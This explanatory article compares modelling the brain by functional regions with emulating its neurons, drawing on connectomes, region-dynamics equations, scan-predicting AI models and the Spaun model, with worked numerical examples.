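# Modelling the brain by functional regions or emulating its neurons: what each approach preserves and loses

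## What does it mean to model a brain from the top down or from the bottom up?

Brain modelling means writing computer programs that reproduce what a brain does, or how it does it. Neuroscientists use such models to study perception, memory and disease. Some researchers hope to go further and build a program that thinks as people do, or one that carries on the memories and habits of a particular person. Top-down modellers start from an ability, such as recognising a face or holding a list of numbers in mind, and build parts that perform it. Bottom-up modellers start from the brain's cells and the connections between them, and expect the abilities to appear once the copy is good enough.

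### Neurons, regions and connectomes

Neurons are the cells that carry the brain's signals. Most simulations rest on a simplified account in which a neuron adds up its inputs until the total reaches a threshold, then sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along its output fibre. The fibre ends at synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where the spike makes the receiving cell more likely to fire (an excitatory connection) or less likely (an inhibitory one). Real neurons don't all work this way. Only a few in the worm *C. elegans* seem to spike, and its motor neurons appear to rely on graded signals instead.

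A connectome maps which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes it as a matrix A, in which the entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. If the map also distinguishes excitatory from inhibitory connections, the entries have plus or minus signs. The matrix omits much of what a working model needs, including the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. A modeller has to measure, fit or guess these.

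Brains differ enormously in size. The worm has 300 neurons and about 10,000 synapses. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) counts 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses in the brain of one adult female fruit fly. The largest brain map to date covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026). That map has 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the mouse brain at 63 to 70 million neurons and the human brain at 86 billion.

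That last figure is less certain than its popularity suggests, because it comes from four male brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that those four brains are compatible with a male average between 73 and 99 billion neurons. A second study, of five elderly women, points to an average between 61 and 73 billion.

Synapses increase faster than neurons as brains get larger. The worm has about 30 synapses per neuron and the fly about 400. A cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, which is more than 4,000 synapses per neuron. The human cortex has 16 billion neurons, with around 10,000 synapses each. Estimates for the whole human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, two million to twenty million times the number in the fly's connectome.

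A region is a much coarser unit, an area of the brain that modellers treat as one part with its own connections and role. In humans, it can contain hundreds of millions of neurons. The same data can be used at either scale. Dorkenwald and colleagues, for example, also reduced their connectome to a map of the projections between 78 regions of the fly brain. The full neuron-by-neuron matrix has more than 19 billion entries, nearly all of them zero, while a matrix of 78 regions has about 6,000. The reduction discards information about which cells within a region exchange signals with which others. Much of the disagreement between supporters of the two strategies is about whether losing this information matters.

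### Two choices behind one pair of words

"Top-down" and "bottom-up" each combine two decisions that a modeller can make separately. The first is whether the model's units are regions or neurons. The second is what constrains the model's parameters, especially the strengths of its connections. The modeller can take these values from measurements of a real brain or choose them, by design or by training, so that the model performs some task.

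Senden, van Albada and colleagues (2023), in *Modular-integrative modeling*, distinguish the two approaches mainly by the second decision. On their account, bottom-up modellers set parameters from biological data and assume that function will emerge. Top-down modellers start with the function. They used to write an algorithm for it by hand, but now they often train a deep neural network, a layered network of simple artificial units, until it solves realistic tasks. Bottom-up models are biologically plausible but limited in function, while top-down models perform well, possibly at the expense of biological plausibility.

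Since the decisions are independent, there are four combinations, and researchers have tried all of them. Two examples model the brain by region. CORnet, a family of image-recognition networks by Kubilius and colleagues, has four parts that correspond to four successive areas of the primate visual system, and training on object recognition sets its connection strengths. Mejias and colleagues instead built a model of the macaque cortex from anatomy. It has 30 areas, linked according to connections that anatomists have traced in monkeys, and it represents each area by the average activity of an excitatory and an inhibitory population.

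The macaque model is a region-dynamics model, in which a few equations describe each region's average activity and measured long-distance connections link the regions. *Evolution With Purpose* (2026) notes that models of this type can reproduce several features of a resting brain, including which regions rise and fall in activity together and how that pattern changes over time. These models rarely perform tasks, though the macaque model is a partial exception because it can hold information in working memory without being trained to.

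Shiu and colleagues (2024) modelled the whole fly brain at the level of neurons, using the same connectome that Dorkenwald and colleagues describe. The model contains more than 127,000 neurons, all with identical electrical properties. The number of synapses in each connection sets its relative strength, so only one overall constant had to be fitted.

Cowley and colleagues (2024) also modelled the fly, but they worked from behaviour. They recorded 459 pairs of courting flies and, in each experimental condition, silenced one of 23 types of visual neuron in the male. They then trained a network to predict the male's movements and song from what he saw. The network passed all its information through a narrow layer of 23 units, one for each neuron type. When the data came from a male with a silenced type, they set the matching unit to zero, which pushed each unit to learn the function of its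 neuron type. When they later recorded from five of the types in living flies, the model's activity showed a 35% correlation with the real responses, although it had learned from behaviour alone. The model is only loosely neuron-level, because each unit stands for a type of neuron rather than a single cell.

| Size of unit | Constraint: the function to perform | Constraint: measured structure |
|---|---|---|
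| Region | CORnet: four visual areas, with training on object recognition | Mejias and colleagues: 30 areas of macaque cortex, with traced connections |
| Neuron (or neuron type) | Cowley and colleagues: 23 visual neuron types, with training on courtship behaviour | Shiu and colleagues: over 127,000 fly neurons, with connections from the connectome |

Authors use "top-down" and "bottom-up" for different distinctions, so readers need to check which one an author means. Senden, Dalla Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Whole-Brain Models*, call region models "bottom-up" when they are built from anatomy, even though their units are as large as CORnet's, and call deep networks that learn tasks "top-down". *Top-down and bottom-up neuroscience* (2025) uses the terms for two research cultures that strike different balances between solid answers and important questions.

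The more specific terms "functional model" and "neural emulation" avoid the confusion. A functional model is designed or trained to do what the brain or its regions do, whatever its parts are made of. Spaun is therefore a functional model, even though it consists of simulated spiking neurons. A neural emulation reproduces a brain's neurons and connections so that its activity has the same causes as the original's. Region-dynamics models are neither. Their structure comes from measurement, but they contain no neurons, and most of them don't perform psychological tasks.

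### Simulation and emulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science, where an emulator lets a new computer run software for an old one by reproducing the old machine's memory and processor in code. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) applied the idea to brains. In their usage, a simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also matches the internal causes of those results, at some suitable level of description.

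They give a stricter version in a footnote. Let a system have an internal state x that changes by a rule f under inputs I, and let a second rule g turn the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t)).

A model has its own state X and its own rules F and G. It simulates the system if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Without that condition, a well-chosen G could produce the right outputs from the wrong internal process.

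Brain emulations cannot meet the strict definition because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the emulation behave within the range expected of the original under the same noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues adopt this distinction and illustrate it with a large language model, a program that learns the statistical patterns of text, trained on one person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely generate an invented but plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The difference arises because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain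 that wrote it, and many different brains could have produced the same pages. This is a thought experiment, so it relies on the argument about information rather than on a measured failure.

A model can be an emulation in this sense without being a good one. Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum requirements for an emulation and treat faithfulness, which is how closely the model's predictions match biological measurements, as a separate quantity. A crude emulation could predict an animal's behaviour less well than a good simulation does.

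Both definitions also leave the level of detail open. The 2008 roadmap lists eleven levels, from abstract information processing at the top to quantum interactions at the bottom. Connected brain regions are level 2 and networks of spiking neurons are level 4. The definition therefore allows an emulation made of regions, but it would work only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation at that level, meaning that large-scale behaviour does not depend on small-scale details. Computers have scale separation, so an emulator can reproduce a chip's logic without modelling the electric currents that carry it out. Turbulent fluids do not, so forecasting the large eddies requires modelling the small ones too.

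Whether the brain has such a break, and where, is an empirical question. The roadmap cites an experiment in which stimulating single neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, which is a problem for models that average over whole regions. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected an emulation to need levels 4 to 6, meaning spiking neurons and possibly their membrane currents and chemistry. Two were more hopeful about coarser models. One participant, John Fiala, thought level 4 was the minimum needed to capture the specificity of an individual brain. These were the opinions of a small group in 2007, and no one has yet built a model that would test them.

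### From a parts list to a person

Sandberg and Bostrom also set out what success would consist of, as a series of criteria that runs from raw data to a particular person:

- 1a, parts list: an inventory of everything in the brain at a given size scale, with the properties and interactions of each object.
- 1b, complete scan: a high-resolution three-dimensional image of a whole brain.
- 2, brain database: the scan and the parts list together, so that each object in the brain has a counterpart in the model.
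- 3, functional brain emulation: a running model with a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness.
- 4, species-generic emulation: the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species.
- 5, individual emulation: activity more similar to that of the original brain than to that of any other, with most of the original's memories and skills.
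- 6a, 6b and 6c: the ability to fill a person's social role, conscious experience of the same kind, and survival as the same person.

The first two levels are steps towards an emulation but do not amount to one. "Functional" at level 3 means only that the model runs and produces brain-like activity, which is unrelated to the sense of "functional model" used above. The roadmap's informal test for level 5 is that people who knew the animal whose brain was emulated should be able to recognise it. Sandberg and Bostrom leave level 6 out of their analysis because its criteria are poorly understood and hard to turn into measurements.

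### Three yardsticks

The ladder suits the bottom-up approach, where everything depends on the scan and the database. A functional model has neither, but it might still show some level 4 behaviour. A fair comparison of the two approaches therefore has to measure each of the three middle levels separately.

Human-like cognitive character comes from level 4. It covers the abilities, errors, timing and limits typical of human thought, so a program that never forgets does badly on it. Computational fidelity comes from level 3 and the definition of emulation. It measures whether a model's internal activity matches the original brain's, and whether the match holds after an intervention, such as silencing the same neurons in both. Individual character is level 5 and covers the memories, dispositions and skills of one particular brain. Zanichelli and colleagues make similar divisions. They grade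 a model's outputs separately from its internal make-up, and among the outputs they grade personality separately from the complexity of behaviour. None of the three measures covers consciousness or personal identity (levels 6b and 6c).

A model can do well on one of these and fail another. Senden and colleagues (2026) point to a detailed model of the entire cortex that reproduces neural activity seen in several kinds of recording and at several scales, but cannot produce any meaningful behaviour. It has at least partial computational fidelity but no human-like cognitive character.

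For animals, the first yardstick is behaviour typical of the species, and a model can meet it without reproducing that species' brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington (2026) obtained highly realistic walking from a virtual fly whose "brain" was the connectome of a worm. Accurate prediction of brain activity does not show that a model is faithful to the brain either. Senden and colleagues describe a speech and language model that predicts activity across the brain's language areas during everyday conversation, although its architecture does not resemble the brain's.

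A model can also preserve the other two without preserving individual character. The 2024 fly connectome and an earlier partial map from another fly largely agreed on the number of cells of each type and on the strong connections, and Dorkenwald and colleagues conclude that one map should be useful for studying any normal fly. But the main neurons of the mushroom body, a structure that flies need for learning about smells, vary a great deal between flies. Even genetically identical flies have individual habits that last for days, such as a tendency to turn left or right. A model that captured only the circuits common to all flies could match most recordings and still lack the habits of the fly whose brain was mapped.

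The language model with the diary, by contrast, reproduces some of one person's opinions and turns of phrase but none of the brain activity that produced them. Its childhood memories are invented, so it is an incomplete copy even of that person.

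## How is a brain modelled from its functional regions?

Models that divide the brain into regions differ in what they put inside each one. A group of researchers in Japan uses software modules, each with a job such as estimating where an animal is. Region-dynamics models use an equation for each region's average activity. The newest models, which predict brain scans, don't model what happens inside each region. They are neural networks that learn to output the signal a scanner would record at each point of the brain while someone watches a film or listens to a story.

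### Giving each region a job

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, based in Tokyo, has promoted its approach since 2015 as a way to build artificial general intelligence, meaning software with the full range of human abilities. Yamakawa (2021), in *The whole brain architecture approach*, argues that engineers could combine machine-learning modules in far too many ways to try them all, and that copying the brain's layout would narrow the search. The initiative plans to build a module for each part of the brain, such as the hippocampus or the basal ganglia, and to link the modules along the same routes as the brain's pathways. The result would be a functional model, because each module performs a task, but its structure would come from anatomy.

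Few people know enough neuroscience and software engineering to do all this alone, so Yamakawa splits the work. People with neuroscience training write a specification, called a brain reference architecture, and programmers build from it. The specification contains a wiring diagram, in which the nodes are circuits and the arrows are bundles of nerve fibres, and a software plan, in which each component performs one function and corresponds to a circuit in the wiring diagram. Yamakawa calls the plan a "hypothetical component diagram" because nobody can guarantee that the brain works that way.

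The smallest circuit in the wiring diagram is a group of neurons of the same type in the same place. Yamakawa chose this size because a receiving neuron distinguishes its inputs by cell type, so all the cells of one type can count as a single source of signals, like one variable in a program. Yamakawa thought that large structures, such as the whole neocortex, would be too coarse to reproduce behaviour, and that including the chemistry inside neurons would make the model too complicated and require too much computation.

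The basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain, show how the two diagrams correspond. According to a widely accepted hypothesis, the basal ganglia learn from reward much as a reinforcement-learning program does. In Yamakawa's example, one group of cells in the striatum corresponds to the component that calculates the value of each possible action. The dopamine cells of the substantia nigra correspond to the component that calculates the prediction error, which is roughly the difference between the expected and actual outcomes. The dopamine fibres in the wiring diagram correspond to the arrow that carries this error in the software plan.

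Neuroscientists had a theory of the basal ganglia for Yamakawa to copy, but they have one for only a few regions. They usually look for neurons whose activity tracks something recognisable in the outside world, such as place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot. In most of the brain, signals from many sources mix and no such match is obvious. The initiative's procedure for these regions, structure-constrained interface decomposition, starts from the connections instead, because anatomists have mapped them at this scale across almost the entire brain, at least in rodents. It has three steps:

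1. Choose a region of interest and the overall function it performs, and gather its anatomy. The modeller also checks that some software design could turn the region's inputs into its outputs. These tasks go on in parallel, since each can change the others.
2. Break the overall function into smaller ones and assign them to the circuits, in as many ways as possible. Each complete assignment is a candidate.
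3. Reject the candidates that contradict the connections or other findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development.

Taniguchi, Fukawa and Yamakawa (2021), in *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model*, applied these steps to the hippocampus and its neighbours. Their region of interest includes the entorhinal cortex, the main gateway between the hippocampus and the rest of the cortex. The wiring diagram, based mostly on rodent studies, shows the layers of the entorhinal cortex separately because they send fibres to different places. In the lateral part, for example, layer II projects to the dentate gyrus and CA3, two subdivisions of the hippocampus, while layer III projects to CA1, a third subdivision, and to the adjacent subiculum.

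They chose a robotics problem, simultaneous localisation and mapping, as the overall function. A robot in an unfamiliar building has to work out where it is from a map that it is still drawing. Rats appear to solve a similar problem, since they have place cells in the hippocampus and, in the entorhinal cortex, grid cells that fire at regularly spaced locations.

The next task was to fit a mapping program to the wiring. Taniguchi, Yamakawa and colleagues (2022) retell the example in *A whole brain probabilistic generative model* and compare it with an ordinary robot program. The robot program calculates its next position directly from its current one, whereas the hippocampal version passes the estimate through several components, including one that combines information from different sources and one that groups positions into places. The modellers also had to decide whether each connection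 helps to infer the animal's position from its senses or to predict what the senses should deliver next. In the neocortex, theorists commonly assign inference to the pathways that lead inwards from the senses and prediction to the pathways that lead back. This rule settled the connections between the entorhinal cortex and the visual areas, but it was not enough inside the hippocampus, where the modellers followed the robot program.

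The functions assigned at the centre of the model are therefore based as much on engineering as on the brain. Taniguchi, Fukawa and Yamakawa also carried out the third step only in part. They produced one plausible design, with no rival designs to eliminate, and did not run it. They argue that it would work because it extends mapping programs that already work. Their design shows that the wiring of the hippocampus is compatible with mapping, but a different design might fit the same wiring equally well. Yamakawa accepts this possibility and would let the shared database hold designs that contradict each other, as long as each one passes inspection.

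A later example models the six-layered circuit that repeats across the mammalian neocortex. *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of NY24CanonicalCorticalMicrocircuitsInference* (Yamauchi, Tawatsuji and colleagues, January 2025) takes the circuit's connections from seven earlier publications and proposes that the circuit combines predictions with new evidence according to the rules of probability. In this design, layer 4 carries evidence from the senses, layer 3 carries predictions, and one type of cell in layer 5 carries the updated estimate. Experimenters could test these assignments by recording from each layer. However, Yamauchi and colleagues used only the known connections that the computation required, and the anatomy rules out fewer designs the more freely modellers can select connections.

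The approach has mostly produced designs like these. The first identified a circuit in the entorhinal cortex for path integration, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's movements. *Brain-inspired probabilistic generative model for double articulation analysis of spoken language* (2022) extends the method to speech. The approach has also produced working robots. The 2022 paper on whole-brain models describes one that learned categories of objects, and words for them, by interacting with people and many real objects, and another that learned the names of places.

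A representative prototype models the cortex as learning from unlabelled observations, the basal ganglia as learning from reward, and the cerebellum as learning from corrected errors. This division comes from a hypothesis that the neuroscientist Kenji Doya published in 1999, and the prototype does not use the reference architecture directly. In 2022, supporters of the reference architecture still hoped for one that covers the entire brain "at some point in the future".

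If someone builds such a system, Yamakawa suggests disabling one component and comparing the resulting errors with those of people who have an injury in the matching region. This would test computational fidelity at the scale of regions, and would be a stricter test than checking whether the software performs its task.

### Equations for average activity

Region-dynamics models do without any theory of what a region is for. According to Senden and colleagues, modellers typically measure the connections between regions with diffusion MRI, which follows nerve fibres by the movement of water along them. A simple model has one equation per region:

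τ dr_i/dt = −r_i + F(w r_i + G Σ_j C_ij r_j + I_i)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- r_i is the average activity of region i, usually a firing rate, and dr_i/dt is the speed at which it changes.
- τ is a time constant. The larger it is, the more slowly the region responds.
- −r_i makes activity fade when nothing sustains it.
- F converts a region's total input into activity. It is usually an S-shaped curve, because neurons barely respond to weak input and cannot fire faster than a certain rate.
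- w is the strength with which the region excites itself, through connections among its own neurons.
- C_ij is the strength of the connection from region j to region i, and Σ_j adds up the contributions of all the other regions.
- G scales every long-distance connection by the same amount. Diffusion MRI gives only the relative strengths of the connections, so the modeller has to find G by trial.
- I_i is input from outside the network, such as a sensory signal, an electrode or random noise.

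Two regions are enough to show how this works. Let F leave its input unchanged, let w be 0.5, and let the connection (G times C) be 0.3 in each direction. Region 1 receives an outside input of 1 and region 2 receives none. Activity stops changing when dr_i/dt is zero in both regions, which gives:

r_1 = 0.5 r_1 + 0.3 r_2 + 1

r_2 = 0.5 r_2 + 0.3 r_1

The second equation gives r_2 = 0.6 r_1. Substituting this into the first gives 0.32 r_1 = 1, so region 1 settles at 3.125 and region 2 at 1.875. If a surgeon cut the link, both terms with 0.3 would disappear and the regions would settle at 2 and 0. All of region 2's activity depends on the link, and so does more than a third of region 1's, because region 2 returns some of the activity it receives.

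The equations also give the timing. If both regions start at zero, region 1 reaches 0.80 after one time constant, while region 2 reaches only 0.11. After five time constants they are at 2.19 and 0.97. Raising the connection strength from 0.3 to 0.4 moves the final values to 5.56 and 4.44. At 0.5, the two regions excite each other so strongly that their activity grows without limit. In a realistic model the S-shaped F prevents this runaway growth, but G still determines whether the network is sluggish or close to instability.

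The model describes how activity spreads through the brain but not what the activity represents. If region 1 were part of the visual cortex, an input of 1 could come from a face or a house, and region 2 would settle at 1.875 either way. Because they leave out what activity represents, most region-dynamics models cannot perform a task and reveal almost nothing about human-like cognitive character.

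Modellers mainly test these models by comparing them with scans of people at rest. Functional MRI measures blood oxygen, which rises a few seconds after neurons become active, so modellers add equations that turn the model's activity into a predicted oxygen signal. They then calculate how closely the signals from each pair of regions rise and fall together in the model, and compare this with the same calculation for the scan. With 100 regions, there are 4,950 pairs to compare.

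The two-region example shows where such correlations come from. Suppose each region receives its own random noise instead of a steady input. The link makes the regions fluctuate partly together, with a correlation of 0.3 / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Without the link, the correlation is zero. A map of the connections therefore contains a good deal of information about which regions will be active together, but none about what the person is thinking.

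According to Senden and colleagues, these models reproduce the general pattern in resting scans and have helped researchers study how activity changes in sleep, after brain damage, in disease and under drugs. Some models use the connections of an individual patient. How closely a model matches the scans depends on how finely the modeller divides the brain and how much scanning went into the comparison, so no single figure summarises it.

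A close match is also weaker evidence than it appears, because modellers often choose G to maximise the agreement. Different settings can also give the same result. In the example, self-excitation of 0.25 and a link of 0.45 also produce a correlation of 0.6, so a modeller could not determine from the scan alone which pair of values was right. But the model does have separate parts that act on one another, so a researcher can remove a connection, calculate what should happen everywhere else, and test that prediction in patients or animals.

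### Predicting scans from sights and sounds

The third method starts with the person's surroundings. Researchers scan people while they watch films, listen to podcasts or read, and then train a network to predict the scan from the film, the sound or the text. In the simplest design, an existing AI model first converts the film into a list of features, φ_1, φ_2 and so on, that change from moment to moment. The predicted signal at point v of the brain is a weighted sum of them:

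y_v(t) = Σ_k W_vk φ_k(t)

Training sets the weights W_vk. The researchers then test the network on material it was not trained on and score it by the correlation between the predicted and measured signals at each point.

The most ambitious example so far for human scans is TRIBE v2, which Meta released in March 2026. As The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it* explains, it feeds features from ready-made video, audio and language networks into a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. The transformer then predicts activity across the cortex. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) reports a resolution 70 times higher than that of similar models, and presents the model as a way to test theories without recruiting people. Resolution here means how finely the model divides the brain, not how accurate it is at each point. The model predicts a scan from a film,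 but The Goan points out that it cannot infer a person's mental state from a scan.

In animals, researchers can train such models on recordings of individual neurons. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes a model of the mouse visual cortex that Andreas Tolias and colleagues at Stanford created in 2025. They recorded neurons while mice watched action films, and the trained model can predict how those neurons would respond to new images. Nobody can record healthy people this way because it requires opening the skull.

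A model can predict brain activity without resembling the brain. Mesgarani (2026), in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance of audio models*, examined three speech-processing networks, using recordings from electrodes inside the brains of people listening to a podcast. The networks predicted the recordings well, but most of their success came from simple properties of speech that a linguist could list in advance, such as its sound frequencies, phonemes and grammar. Much of the match therefore reflected what was in the podcast, and any system that extracted the same properties could achieve that part, however it worked inside. The networks also contained information about meaning that the simpler acoustic properties could not account for, and larger networks contained more of it.

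A stricter test is to use a model to control the brain. In the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), Harvard researchers compared several leading models that predicted the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys about equally well. They used each model to design images meant to set a neuron's firing to chosen levels, then showed the images to monkeys. The models differed in how well they controlled the neurons, which prediction scores alone would not have shown.

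*Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) proposes a different use for AI models, which were not designed to explain the brain. Researchers would experiment on them as biologists do on laboratory animals, by disturbing them and watching what changes. The paper also describes "brain-tuning", in which researchers further train an existing language model so that its internal activity comes to resemble recordings of a person's brain during a natural activity. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, objects in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026) that scientists do not yet understand the AI models either, so they cannot use them to explain the brain.

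The largest new attempt to use this method is the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which began on 2 November 2026. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team hopes to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years. That would be around 140 hours per person. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

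The project will use two kinds of scanner because each has a serious weakness. A 7-tesla MRI machine, more than twice as strong as an ordinary hospital scanner, can locate activity to within about a millimetre, but the oxygen signal it measures is slow. The other scanner is a helmet of sensors that detect the magnetic fields from neurons' electrical currents. It is accurate to the millisecond but poor at locating the source. In the first of ten planned studies, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements about them and describe them aloud, first in one scanner and then in the other. The two machines will therefore never record the same moment of brain activity, and the model will have to combine their data.

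The boldest idea in Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) is the super-resolution hypothesis. If a single model has to match the precise locations, the precise timing and the person's behaviour together, the researchers expect its internal activity to become more detailed than either recording, with a resolution close to that of electrodes inside the brain. This could work if very few internal processes match all three. If many do, the extra detail will be an artefact of the model. The team plans to test the model on new tasks and on other laboratories' data, which would expose poor predictions of scans. But a model could predict scans well and still have the wrong fine detail, and detecting that would require recordings from inside the brain.

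Computing power does not seem to be the main obstacle. Stanford's *Training POC for 80B-Parameter Brain Model on Marlowe Completed* describes a 24-hour trial on 192 processors of the university's cluster, run by the group of Dan Yamins, one of the project's researchers. The trial showed that a brain-inspired network with 80 billion adjustable values can be trained at that scale. A 30-day run of a smaller network, with 32 billion values, was due to follow. The human data are further off. Chan (2026) reported in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that on 11 November the team was still waiting for ethical approval to recruit participants.

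The Transmitter reported at the launch that questions remained about the project's feasibility and scientific usefulness. The question of usefulness applies to the whole method, on which several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars. On 11 November, The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) covered a published exchange between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault. They debated whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

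The answer matters for the project's medical aims. Chan quotes Yamins asking where a doctor would have to intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one. A network trained on films and sounds learns how healthy brains respond to them. In a design like TRIBE v2's, the predicted activity of one region has no effect on any other, so switching off a region would change nothing elsewhere in the model. To answer Yamins's question, a model needs internal parts that influence one another as brain regions do, and data from brains that have undergone an intervention.

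### What disappears in the average

All these models treat large groups of neurons as single units, though the groups differ in size. The Japanese approach comes closest to cellular detail because it represents different types of neuron separately. A region-dynamics model may use one number to represent hundreds of millions of neurons. A scan at millimetre resolution falls between the two, with each point covering tens of thousands of neurons.

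The first loss is the pattern of activity within the group. If 10 neurons in a group of 100 are active at a time, there are about 17 trillion possible sets of active neurons, all with the same average activity. If one set responds to a friend's face and another to a stranger's, a model of the average cannot distinguish the two people. Scan-predicting models avoid part of this problem because they cover many small points, and the pattern across those points can differ even when the total does not. The software modules of the Japanese approach can also tell faces apart, but they use patterns learned in training, which need not resemble the brain's.

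Averaging can also give the wrong amount of activity. Suppose that neurons fire only when their input exceeds 1.5, and that half the neurons in a region receive an input of 2 while the rest receive none. Half the neurons fire, but the average input is 1, so a model that applies the threshold to the average predicts that none do. Modellers can reduce this error by replacing the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, but the right curve depends on how the inputs vary across the neurons, and that variation can change from moment to moment.

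Connections lose detail in the same way. A region-dynamics model has one value, C_ij, for all the fibres that run from one region to another. When an animal learns, some synapses strengthen and others weaken. If these changes cancel out, C_ij stays the same even though the animal has formed a new memory.

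## How human-like is the thinking of a functional model?

A model can lose the detail inside each region and still behave like a person. *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith and colleagues, 2012) describes Spaun, a program that reads digits through a simulated eye and writes its answers with a simulated arm. Like people, it forgets the middle of a long list more often than the ends. It has 2.5 million spiking neurons, about one for every 34,000 in a human brain. Centaur, a language model from 2025, has no spiking neurons or brain regions, yet it predicts what people choose in a wide range of psychology experiments. Comparing the two models helps to show which features of human thinking need brain-like parts.

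### The parts of Spaun

The name stands for Semantic Pointer Architecture Unified Network. The eye is fixed and receives images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each image lasts 150 milliseconds, and a blank of the same length follows it. The letter A and a number from 0 to 7 tell the model which of eight tasks comes next:

- A0: copy a handwritten digit in the same style.
- A1: recognise a digit and write it in the model's own handwriting.
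- A2: learn which of three choices pays best, when the rewards are random and the odds can change.
- A3: repeat a list of digits in order.
- A4: count on from a starting number.
- A5: answer a question about a list, such as which digit came third.
- A6: complete a pattern from examples. If 0 0 7 4 becomes 7 4 and 0 0 2 4 becomes 2 4, then 0 0 1 4 should become 1 4.
- A7: solve puzzles such as "1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ?", which follow the logic of an intelligence test called Raven's Progressive Matrices.

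Nobody adjusts the model between tasks, and it can perform them in any order.

Eliasmith writes in *Building a Behaving Brain* that Spaun covers about 20 of the roughly 1,000 brain areas that neuroscientists distinguish. Its areas are connected like their counterparts in the brain and use four neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals across synapses. Its cells are point neurons, the usual simplified kind, which have no spatial shape.

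The visual areas compress the 784 pixel values of an image into a list of 50 numbers, which Eliasmith calls a semantic pointer. Similar images produce similar pointers, and a pointer is easier to store and pass on than the image. Areas in the frontal lobe hold pointers in working memory, the basal ganglia control where they go next, and the motor areas expand them into arm movements.

The designers worked out in advance how the neurons should do all this. Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith (2012), in *Spaun*, explain the method, which turns a calculation into a set of connections. A group of neurons jointly represents a vector x, which is an ordered list of numbers. Suppose a second group should represent the result of applying some operation M to x. The connection from neuron i in the first group to neuron j in the second then needs this strength:

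ω_ij = α_j e_j · (M d_i)

- d_i is the contribution of neuron i when someone reads x from the firing of the whole group.
- M is the operation, such as doubling every number in the list.
- e_j is the vector to which neuron j responds most strongly.
- α_j is the sensitivity of neuron j to its input.

If M leaves x unchanged and the group connects back to itself, the group's activity keeps representing x after the input ends. Spaun's working memory relies on loops of this kind.

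The basal ganglia apply rules that the designers wrote. One rule sends the contents of working memory to the motor system if the eye receives a question mark and the task is number 1. The same method translates each rule into connection strengths, so the finished model contains only neurons and synapses.

### Storing a list as one vector

To repeat a list, Spaun has to store the digits and their order. Adding the vectors for the digits would lose the order, because ONE + TWO is the same as TWO + ONE. The model therefore combines each digit with a vector for its position before adding anything. The combining operation is circular convolution, written ⊗. For two vectors a and b, element k of the result is:

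(a ⊗ b)_k = Σ_j a_j b_(k−j)

The positions run in a circle, so the one before the first is the last. Three dimensions are enough to show the calculation. Let TWO be (1, 2, 0) and let P1, the vector for the first position, be (0, 1, 0):

- first element: 1×0 + 2×0 + 0×1 = 0
- second element: 1×1 + 2×0 + 0×0 = 1
- third element: 1×0 + 2×1 + 0×0 = 2

The result is (0, 1, 2). Convolving with P1 has moved every number one place to the right and the last number to the front. Convolving with (0, 0, 1) moves every number two more places, which returns them all to their starting positions and gives (1, 2, 0), or TWO. The model therefore retrieves the item in first position by convolving its memory with (0, 0, 1).

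With a single item the recovery is perfect. Now add a second digit, FIVE, with the vector (0, −1, 2). *Eliasmith 2012 Supplemental II* (2012), a blogger's notes on the technical supplement to the Spaun paper, explains that the designers made each position vector by convolving the previous one with the first. P2 is therefore P1 ⊗ P1, or (0, 0, 1), and FIVE ⊗ P2 is (−1, 2, 0). The memory of the list "2, 5" is the sum of the two bound pairs:

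(0, 1, 2) + (−1, 2, 0) = (−1, 3, 2)

Asking for the first item now gives (3, 2, −1) instead of (1, 2, 0). The difference, (2, 0, −1), is FIVE, which the operation has scrambled but not removed. A clean-up stage deals with this by comparing the result with the vectors of known items. *A Spiking Neuron Model of Serial-Order Recall* (Choo and Eliasmith), the source of Spaun's method for lists, uses the items on the list as the known items. Multiplying the vectors element by element and adding the products gives a score of 7 for TWO and −4 for FIVE, so the model correctly answers TWO.

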